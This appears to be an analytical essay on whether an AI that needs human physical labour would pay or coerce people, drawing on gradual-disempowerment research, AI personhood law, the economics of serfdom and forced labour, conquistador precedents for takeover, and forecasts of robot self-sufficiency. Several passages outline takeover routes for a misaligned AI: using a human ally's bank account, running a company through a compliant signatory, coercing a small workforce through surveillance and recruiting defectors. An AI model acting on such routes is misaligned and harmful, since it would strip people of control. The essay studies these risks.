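In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a small group of human rulers with no AI among them, so the third measure is needed to distinguish human rule from AI rule. Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to recover from an end state in which AIs were in charge, because the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

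He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in fields such as military operations and critical infrastructure, and checking whether an organisation could take decisions back from AI. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess new AI models in this way.

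The model is useful for defining what a loss of control would look like, but it isn't evidence that one is under way. It also shows that employment is weak evidence of human control. By its measures, an AI could employ ten million people without any of them belonging to a decisive coalition. Employment might even rise while people's share in decisions fell.

### Institutions that need people

People steer governments and economies deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence may matter more, although it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen it missing.

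In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend, and firms pay those wages because they need people's work. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, have less reason to listen to them. Even a dictator relies on police, who may refuse an order.

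AI could remove these restraints without anyone planning it. If firms and governments replaced people because AI was cheaper or better, tax revenue would come from AI profits, and software would do the work of officials and police. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might stay rich but lose their influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems had outbid them.

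Their argument is about human thought as well as human labour, so it does not settle what would happen if AI took over the thinking and people kept the physical work. People would surely keep some influence. They would still earn wages, spend them and pay tax, and a police officer who had to be there in person could still refuse to make an arrest. How much influence they kept would depend on how many of them the economy needed. A state that got a tenth of its revenue from electricians and builders, and the rest from AI companies, would be close to a rentier state even if it could not function without those workers.

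The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. The model assumes that the tasks machines can't do run out after a fixed time, which a lasting need for physical labour would prevent. But while wages were rising, workers would find it hard to tell whether a collapse would follow.

Important work could drift away from human values even while people still do part of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against AIs alone. The drift could happen if those teams work faster but produce results that reflect human values less well.

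One commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that criticises the paper, suggested that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. Someone replied that the worst governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but only because those governments needed them. This is a good reason to think that people would survive if AI systems needed them, but a much weaker reason to think they would be in control, since the citizens of those governments generally were not.

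### Would people keep the money?

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but asks why AI systems would end up owning anything. By default, people own the machines and can have AI invest the profits for them. If AIs did earn wages, they could copy themselves so easily that competition would push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50%. He expects wealth to end up with a small number of people, which he considers a serious danger, but a different one from all of humanity losing power. He guesses that this second danger, if AI systems are aligned, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

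The point about wages affects whether an AI could build up money from each errand. One commenter on the essay objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and keep their lead. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't reach the limit but thought they might come close. An agent with a scarce advantage, such as a large record of reliable workers, seems a likely exception.

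One of the paper's authors replied that income from property depends on a state willing to protect it, so people would rely on the state just when it needed them less. Another commenter added that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is perhaps the best argument that a lasting need for physical labour would help people, because they could fall back on work if the owners of the AI, or the AI itself, stopped paying them.

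The same author warned that money can still be collected in someone's name long after he has lost control of it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends it. A critic answered that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. If AI followed that pattern, people would see a fight coming. Both sides agree that a title can outlast the power it once carried. Similarly, a person could remain the named holder of the bank account behind an AI agent after losing control of the money in it.

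Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that the paper as a whole describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as depositors do when a rumour causes a bank run. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause a large social conflict well before AI was capable of taking control.

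This is a fair correction, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they began, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Whether the opposition would succeed seems to depend partly on who does the physical labour, because people who run power stations can refuse to work as well as protest. The refusal example suggests that opposition from ten thousand people in essential jobs would matter more than opposition from a much larger number of other people.

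Jan Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* responds to people who expect one institution to protect humans if another stops needing them. They say the state will redistribute money if the economy stops needing people, and culture and democracy will restrain the state if it stops needing them. Kulveit thinks each answer is reasonable by itself, but that together they fail because all these institutions would need people less at the same time. Some alignment researchers tell him that future AIs will solve the problem. He answers that companies and governments will build those AIs, which will probably serve whoever built them. His argument about institutions is somewhat weaker if people remain necessary for physical work, because the need for them would then not disappear everywhere at once.

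### What the law allows an AI to own, sign and employ

For now, the law is consistent with Davidson's view. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) describes legal personhood as the ability to have rights and obligations, such as owning property, making contracts, opening a bank account and being liable for harm.

AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, which stops their judges from recognising it later. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin proposed barring AI systems from activities including owning property and holding corporate office.

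English law starts from the same position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement in July 2026 on who is liable when AI causes harm. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce reasons that an AI can't be liable because it has no legal personality, so others must be responsible. The statement is less useful on hiring, because its draft did not cover how contracts are formed, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discussed legal personality for AI in 2025. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission said it was not clear any current system was advanced enough to warrant it, but expected the option to come up more often.

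An AI agent therefore can't own the $40 it pays for a parcel errand. The money belongs to whoever holds the account. The agent also can't be a party to the agreement with the worker, as JURIST pointed out, so a person or company behind it is bound instead. Any employer would also have to be a person or company, because an employer must be able to owe wages. Whether the worker counts as an employee is a separate question, which laws on platform work are meant to settle.

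These rules determine who is responsible, but they don't prevent an AI from spending money. An agent with the password to an account can pay people until the owner notices. A misaligned AI could also use an account belonging to one of the human allies Karnofsky describes. That person would hold all the legal powers while doing what the AI asked.

AI might also get around the legal limits by running a company, which can already own property, sign contracts and employ people. AI Frontiers points out that the state bans don't address whether AI agents may do this. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that AI would have to be capable of legal personhood before it could manage a company. He proposes that the owners approve certain decisions, monitor the AI and keep the power to remove it. In the terms of the RAND model, the owners could then still settle the most important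 question, whether the AI stays.

Argentina's government wants to make such companies legal. In May 2026, it sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations". AI agents or robots could run these companies, which could hold assets and sign contracts without human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous kind would still need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. When formed, such a company would need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. It would also need a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply.

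The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would be clearly accountable for what these companies did. President Javier Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a company has assets that its victims can claim, and that courts can dissolve it. He argued that if AI firms are riskier than others, it matters more that they have assets to seize. Brakel worries about the opposite effect, in which an existing firm sets up an AI entity to take its worst risks and lets it go bankrupt.

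Milei's argument resembles Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs property. Assets that a court can seize give an AI a reason to behave, but neither argument accounts for the AI using those assets to pay workers. AI Frontiers opposes blanket bans on AI personhood, yet accepts that an AI could use property and contracts to gather wealth and power while leaving everyone else worse off, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so even without legal status.

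Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own, but expect this to be a stopgap. The more money a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that gives up the gains from AI ownership may fall behind one that doesn't. Tennessee and Argentina are already moving in opposite directions on such restrictions.

Under the Argentine bill, the company could not do certain things without its human representative's signature, so he would have the formal power to stop them. But the company would need only one representative, and a great many people could do the job. It could replace him with somebody who signed everything, unless the law limited who could serve or made him personally liable for what he signed.

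## Historical evidence on hired and forced labour

According to premise 5, an AI that needs people's physical work has reason to keep them willing and paid. Landowners, factory owners and conquerors have also needed other people's work, and many of them took it by force. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains this in a way that counts against the premise. It argues that masters gain most from force where workers are scarce, which is also where they need each worker most.

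### Scarce workers and plentiful land

Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm, and anyone can have a farm. The family won't work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks, so hiring it leaves him with nothing. If the government gave the landowners all the land, they would still compete for workers and bid the wage up to nearly 100 sacks. But if the law forbids the family to leave, its landowner can take everything above what the family needs to live on, which is 60 sacks if it needs 40.

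Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers. Russia's rulers, however, needed landowners, because they relied on soldiers whom taxes couldn't pay for and gave them estates to live off. They spent 50 of the 103 years after 1492 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden. Then the conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better land, and peasants left central Russia to farm it. The largest landowners outbid the soldiers for those who stayed. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and peasants who had been free before 1550 were serfs a century later.

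The same reasoning explains how serfdom might end. Once a country fills up, an extra family may add only 45 sacks to the harvest. A free family then earns little more than the 40 sacks it needs to survive, so an owner would gain little by keeping it in serfdom. Domar expected such peasants to become free, provided they stayed poor.

Premise 4 rests partly on the idea that threatened people work badly. Domar accepts that a free worker may produce more than a slave, but the employer also has to pay him more. A slave owner gains by switching to free workers only if

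Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws,

where Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce, and Wf and Ws are what each of them costs. If a free worker produces 120 sacks and costs 100, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30, the owner makes 20 from the free worker and 50 from the slave. Slavery makes the country poorer in this example, but it makes the owner richer. Better technology doesn't reliably change the sum. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton from its seeds, greatly increased the profits of American slavery.

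The Black Death is the hardest case for Domar's hypothesis. It killed so many people after 1348 that land became plentiful in England, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here and suggested a political explanation instead. Landowners, he thought, could not unite behind a ban on movement because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He also conceded that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom, since the outcome depends on what the government does.

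Most economic historians went further and rejected the hypothesis, because serfdom declined in some countries after the plague and grew harsher in others. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, point out that those countries also had different institutions, which could hide any effect of scarce labour. They therefore compared villages within one country, Bohemia, using records from 1757. An earlier version by Klein and Ogilvie (2017) covered 11,349 villages, 84 per cent of which owed their landlords forced labour. Landlords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker. The effect was modest but in the direction Domar expected.

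Raster's *Contagious coercion* (2023) reached a similar result for Estonia, where plagues killed far more people in some places than others. He collected thousands of contracts that set out how much work serfs owed. Labour scarcity substantially increased these obligations, especially where serfs had few other ways to make a living.

### When employers choose force

A shortage of workers can thus lead to either freedom or serfdom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model to explain which. In their model, an employer who already has a worker decides how much to spend on "guns", which include guards and weapons but also confiscating identity papers or setting up courts that favour employers. He then offers a contract with a wage if the job succeeds and perhaps a punishment if it fails.

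The worker can refuse and run away. Her outside option, meaning what she could get elsewhere, is worth ū, but the employer's guns reduce it by g. She accepts the job if

expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ ū − g.

Each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the job succeeds, which happens with probability a, so the cut saves him a on average. He keeps adding force until the next unit would cost as much as it saved:

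η × χ′(g) = a.

Here χ′(g) is how steeply the cost of force rises, and η is higher where laws or technology make force more expensive. A threat that lets an employer cut a bonus by $10 saves him $9 on average if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only $5 if she succeeds half the time. Effort makes success more likely, so employers use more force when they want more effort.

It follows that employers use more force when what workers produce is more valuable, and less when force costs more or workers have better alternatives. Better alternatives reduce force because they make a worker more expensive to motivate, so her employer settles for less effort from her, and force then saves him less. One might instead expect an employer to threaten a worker more if she had somewhere better to go.

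In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which encourages employers to use force. It also improves workers' outside options, which discourages force. Force increases only if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the Black Death, western European serfs could escape to towns, while eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns and sold grain to the west at good prices. This is a plausible explanation of why the two regions diverged, and the Estonian results fit it.

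Two other results matter for AI. First, a worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from forcing her to work. A very capable AI that made its workers more productive would have the same incentive. Second, forced workers can earn about as much money as free ones, so an AI that paid people well could still be coercing them.

The model also weakens the argument that an AI would avoid force because force is wasteful. In the model, force always leaves the employer and worker with less in total, but the employer still uses it because he gets more for himself.

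The model assumes that employers don't compete to attract workers. This fits AI agents badly, at least for now, because an agent that posts an errand on a website has to offer something a stranger will accept. However, Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that many forced jobs today begin with an attractive offer. Employers promise good conditions at a plantation or mine, then don't let workers leave once they arrive.

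### Prosecuting workers in industrial Britain

Force continued after people began to work for wages. Until 1875, breaking an employment contract was a crime for British workers under master and servant law. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) asked whether employers prosecuted more workers when demand for labour rose.

Naidu and Yuchtman used changes in textile, iron and coal prices that came from outside the local labour market, because many other things change in a boom and comparing good years with bad ones could mislead. A rise in the price of iron, for instance, makes workers more valuable in an ironmaking district but matters much less elsewhere. In all three industries, higher demand for labour led to more prosecutions. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had had more prosecutions. Wages also began to respond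 more strongly to demand.

Naidu and Yuchtman see some benefit to workers in the old law. Because workers couldn't easily leave during a boom, employers could offer them lower but steadier wages. However, workers were less able to use a labour shortage to raise their pay.

The evidence is weaker than it first seemed. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables and then varied the method. The results held up in half of these checks, and the test statistics were on average 74 per cent as large as in the original. The link between demand and prosecutions changed noticeably when the report compared these prosecutions with those for other offences, and when it allowed for different changes over time in each region. It is still reasonable to think that British employers used the courts to hold on to workers,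 but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why needing workers is not enough

All this is a serious problem for premise 5. An employer who needs workers has more reason to offer high wages, but also more to gain by stopping them from leaving. Workers benefit from being needed when they can go elsewhere and forcing them is expensive.

Employers can also make workers' alternatives worse. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, studied 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In their account, plantation owners could lobby governments to evict and jail people who farmed land they didn't own. This would make life outside the plantations worse, so the owners could pay their workers less. An AI might similarly lobby against welfare payments or buy up the land and businesses that gave people another way to live.

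The historical evidence supports premise 4 somewhat better. Landlords and manufacturers could rely on courts and officials to punish people who left. In Bohemia, the state required landlords to return one another's runaway serfs. An AI without robots or a friendly government would have to hire its own enforcers, who might take the money and go to the police. At that stage, paying people to work would probably be cheaper than forcing them. If the AI later gained influence over a government, forcing them would become cheaper, and it might stop paying people whose work it still needed.

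Software may also make some kinds of coercion easier. Klein and colleagues describe how Bohemian landlords used forced labour for simple tasks that were easy to supervise, and paid people for work that required care or skill. An AI that could watch every worker through a camera might be able to force people to do much harder work. It would still have to punish those who refused, but it could do so remotely, by publishing their secrets or shutting them out of a marketplace.

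Competition between AI systems would help workers only as long as it lasted. Russian magnates offered peasants privileges and protection to lure them from other estates, and the peasants lost these allies when the tsars broke the magnates' power. If rival AIs agreed not to hire one another's workers, those workers could lose the benefits of competition in much the same way, without any law.

### Outsiders who ruled through local people

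Landlords ruled people who already lived under their authority. An AI with few robot bodies would start out more like a small group of foreigners, who have to find people willing to act for them.

In 1521, about 900 Spaniards under Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Historians' estimates of the number of their Indigenous allies range from tens of thousands to about 200,000. Even with 45,000 allies, Spaniards would have made up only 2 per cent of the army. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought Cortés before joining him. He offered them a chance to defeat their old enemy, the Aztecs, rather than a wage.

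The Spaniards combined these alliances with deception and violence. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and then took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting and ambushed him. They collected a huge ransom in gold and silver, then killed him anyway. The priest Bartolomé de Las Casas described massacres by both Cortés and Pizarro, as Winter recounts in *Conquest*. Once in power, the Spaniards relied heavily on forced labour in mines and on estates.

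Much of the story of the conquest comes from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, observes that the Spanish used their notes, letters and memoirs to present the conquest as a just war and the native population as childish. These writers had little reason to give their allies full credit, so the usual story may exaggerate what a few Spaniards achieved.

The East India Company, a British trading company that came to rule much of India, is a better example of gaining power by paying people. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it had about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two thirds of them Indians, known as sepoys. It also had a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, who held back his troops. The Company made him ruler of Bengal. In 1765, it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it could then use the revenue to pay Indian soldiers. The soldiers helped it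 conquer more territory to tax. This is close to what premise 6 describes, since the sepoys did most of the fighting while the Company chose the wars.

The Company used force against its own employees too. When sepoys at Barrackpore refused to march to war in Burma in 1824, British artillery fired on them. In 1857, most of its Bengal army rebelled. By then, more than four in five soldiers in British India were Indian, so the Company depended on them, and a united refusal could well have ended British rule. But the Company could replace the soldiers who rebelled, because its armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, the British recruited new soldiers in Punjab, and more troops arrived from Britain. The rebellion failed, though the British government took over from the Company in 1858.

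### The conquests as precedents for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses the Spanish conquests led by Cortés and Pizarro to challenge the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* also covers Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, yet he had largely completed his plan by 1513. Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages in technology and strategy let small groups defeat much larger societies, partly by turning local people into soldiers. An AI might do the same long before it could defeat everyone at once.

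He writes that he is not a historian, and that one set of cases is suggestive but proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

One objection is that disease defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo replies that it played no part in Afonso's success. This is only a partial answer, because Afonso held a string of ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. The East India Company would have been a better example, since it came to rule a vast population without the help of a new epidemic.

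Another objection is that a conqueror has to leave soldiers behind in every place he takes and can't get many new ones from the people he has defeated. Kokotajlo answers that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring empires as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs. This is a strong reply, and the Company's use of sepoys supports it.

Some critics deny that the Spaniards conquered Mexico, given how much their allies did and how much local power survived. Kokotajlo points to the destruction of temples and the dreadful conditions in the silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, which he considers close enough to conquest for his purposes. He seems right about the outcome, but the objection shows that the allies were pursuing their own goals. For a time, both they and the Spaniards could reasonably think that they were using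 the other. People who helped a misaligned AI defeat a rival company or country might likewise believe, mistakenly, that they were using it.

A more serious weakness is that all three cases are successes, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition survived. If most AI systems that tried to seize power would fail similarly, a cautious one might prefer to keep trading.

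The conquests also differ from the AI case in two larger ways. Cortés, Pizarro and the Company's officers had bodies and weapons, so they could take a hostage, guard a treasury or shoot a deserter themselves. An AI without robots would have to persuade someone else to do these things. Local people could also see whom they were dealing with. The conquests therefore probably make gaining power look easier than it would be for an AI with few machines.

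On the other hand, machines were not about to replace the people these conquerors ruled. Spain needed miners in Peru for centuries, and the Company always needed soldiers and taxpayers. Both had a large stake in keeping their subjects productive, yet they still treated many of them appallingly. An AI that expected robots to take over the work within a few years would have less reason to avoid mistreating people.

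## Forecasts and industry figures on how long AI needs human workers

How well an AI would treat its workers may thus depend on how soon it could replace them. Forecasts of when AI could do without people range from about five years to never.

### What AI would have to do by itself

Ajeya Cotra defines AI as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. To keep running, it would need robots to repair power stations, the grid and the data centres that house its chips. Cotra writes that to grow, it might also have to mine high-purity quartz, make the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres and power stations. Robots would have to transport all this material and repair the machines that handled it, including other robots.

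An AI with the knowledge to do all this but no mines or robots would not count. Cotra doesn't expect that situation to last, because she thinks AI companies and chip makers would automate their own operations within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of the work.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation, ranging from being able to manage without people to having no use for them. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least something without people, "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached adequacy, because combine harvesters would sit idle without farm workers. Chess has reached supremacy. She expects AI research to pass through all three levels within about five years, and the physical production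 of AI to follow as companies build enough machines.

Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in physical production. An AI at this level could survive without people but would get much more done with them, so it might still hire them. But people would lose most of the leverage they had from being indispensable.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that it will exist within twenty years at less than 10%. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

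Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and a human hand is full of touch sensors. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, offers some good evidence in his August 2026 article for AI Frontiers that clumsy hands can do a lot under skilled control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

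His objection about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for ten to thirty years, and a cut finger heals. A robot prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. The $30,000 robot that saves $5,000 a week in wages would pay for itself in six weeks if it never broke down. If it broke down after every week of work and spent the next week in a repair shop, it would take about thirty weeks to pay for itself at $3,000 per repair, and would never do so at $6,000 per repair.

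Lee is cautious partly because he has been too optimistic before. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and expected the robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. They didn't need a great technical breakthrough, but he suspects they still needed too much repair and human help for a business with thin margins. He expects that making 100 million or a billion robots with all of a person's abilities will take ten to twenty years, even after somebody builds the first one.

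Cotra thinks poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and expects AI to become far more intelligent and speed up the engineering. Lee's examples are therefore somewhat weaker evidence, since human engineers did the work on Starship's robots. But a more intelligent designer would still have to build each new version and run it for months to learn which parts wear out.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that AI will become much better at learning unfamiliar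 jobs by trial and error. Her first point is convincing for the chip plants but less so for the many firms that make obscure parts and materials for them, where there may be less incentive to automate, as the interviewer Clara Collier suggested. For those firms, Cotra's argument depends on robots becoming general enough to do almost any job.

Other jobs are simple but scattered across many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, or be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but Lee thinks a person would have to be on site for the rest.

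Cotra's forecast depends only partly on robots like today's, because a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build airplanes but are nowhere near building a bird. This part of the disagreement is the hardest to settle, because watching robot factories would give little warning of such a discovery.

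### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute the figure. Neither had a count of the staff at chip plants, mines and power stations, and Cotra wants somebody to make one. She suggests starting with how automated the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC already is, then tracking the fall in the number of people the whole supply chain needs.

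The number of human workers AI needs could fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra gave the example of an AI population that depended on a thousand people, directed through cameras and earpieces. Millions of robots would do most of the work, and the people would do what the robots couldn't. Lee agreed that AI could run a whole society by directing people this way, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, because robots would fall short in so many different places.

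Another of Lee's points counts against a long period in which AI needs only a few people. If a thousand people were enough to do the physical work, an AI could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots, even if they were too unreliable for a whole economy.

Cotra cares how many workers AI would need because, if it were only hundreds or thousands, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Suppose one worker in a million would knowingly help an AI seize power. In a world labour force of 3.6 billion, that is 3,600 people. They could fill a thousand jobs, if they had the right skills and could get to the right places, but they would be too few to fill ten million.

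An AI that needed ten million people would have to rely mostly on workers who did not know what they were helping with, or who worked for it through ordinary companies and governments. Threatening that many people individually would be very hard to hide, but threatening a thousand might not be. Premise 4, that paying people is cheaper and less risky than forcing them, could therefore stop being true well before AI became self-sufficient.

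### AI-directed human labour

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, also mentions cameras and earpieces. It divides the growth of an AI-run economy into three stages. In the first, people do the physical work under AI direction. In the second, robots replace them, and factories run by robots build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things, including copies of themselves.

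The first stage needs only better software, so it could begin before good robots exist. Manual workers might wear phones that let an AI watch and listen to them work. The AI would advise each of them in real time, look for ways to improve whole factories, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. AI would also have made most office work worthless, so many office workers would take manual jobs. This closely resembles the situation in the economic argument, except that Forethought is mainly interested in how much the economy would produce.

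Its answer is about ten times as much physical output as today:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers change jobs |

Multiplying the factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds down. It also notes that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, which suggests that some are about twice as productive as others.

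The estimate is probably too high. Multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same gain twice if top firms do well partly because they hire the best workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. And the best workers may be stronger or more practised, though trials of novices guided by AI give some idea of how much instructions can make up for experience.

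The extra workers would also need tools, materials and electricity. Labour earns roughly 60% of income in the United States. Economists often assume that, with this share and a fixed amount of machinery, multiplying labour by some number multiplies output by that number to the power 0.6. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times as much labour, so output would rise by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3, rather than 4. With Forethought's factor of three for better-run firms, output would rise about sevenfold in total. With a factor of 1.5, it would rise about three and a half times.

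Even a gain of three and a half times would give companies an enormous incentive to put AI in charge of manual work. People would be in great demand for physical tasks, and AI would choose what they did from minute to minute. They might also build the robots that replace them. Forethought expects this stage to reach the limits of what human bodies can do, after which further demand for physical work would pay for robots.

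The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought tentatively estimates that it would double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. One of its calculations starts from American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into more buildings and equipment, their value would double in two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The other calculation starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then shortens it again because AI would make design and management cheaper.

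Forethought thinks the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can. That is very speculative, but an AI would stop needing people long before robots multiplied that fast.

### Binder's calculation for a fully automated economy

Binder reaches a similar figure with better data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and of each industry's machines and buildings. Binder uses them to estimate how fast these industries could grow if robots and computers did all the work and almost everything they made went into further growth.

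An economy that makes only one good shows how the calculation works. Let a be the share of output that production uses up as materials, d the share that replaces worn-out machines, and k the amount of machinery it takes to produce one unit of output a year. The fastest possible growth rate is then

g = (1 − a − d) / k.

If materials take 50% of output, replacements take 10%, and each unit of yearly output needs 0.6 units of machinery, then the growth rate g is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67 a year. Growing continuously at that rate, the economy doubles in just over a year. Binder solves the same problem for all industries together and finds the mix that grows fastest. That mix has much more machinery and metal than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods.

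He finds that output could double roughly every year. His technical write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, varies the assumptions. If robot bodies cost $300,000 instead of $30,000 and AI workers needed ten times as much computing power, output would still double in just over two years. With $30,000 robots, factories working at emergency levels, costlier mining and realistic construction delays, it would double in 1.2 years. Consumption matters more than most of these changes. An economy that reinvested only half its output would take about 20 months to double.

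None of this could happen immediately, because today's economy doesn't make enough of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that electricity and other utilities would take four or five years to double, allowing for construction delays and some growth in consumption, and about half as long to double again. If factories ran around the clock, there would be more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

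Binder thinks factories might well employ more people than before during those first years, because investors would compete for anyone who could help build robots. Workers could easily conclude during this boom that AI had made them more secure.

Binder's calculation is good evidence that a shortage of materials or factories would not protect people's jobs for long once machines could do all of them, but it doesn't help predict when that will be. Binder assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots well enough to do every physical one, which is much of what Lee disputes. Binder also says nobody knows whether such an AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The test with robots at ten times the price partly answers Lee's concern about durability, since a robot that wears out quickly is much like an expensive one, but it doesn't cover robots that need people to keep repairing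 them.

Tables of dollar values also can't show whether anyone knows how to expand an industry quickly. A commenter on Part 1 argued that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the machinery an automated economy needs, but added that he had not looked into it in detail and might have missed a problem hidden inside a larger industry. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge in Taiwan, chip production is a likely place for such a problem.

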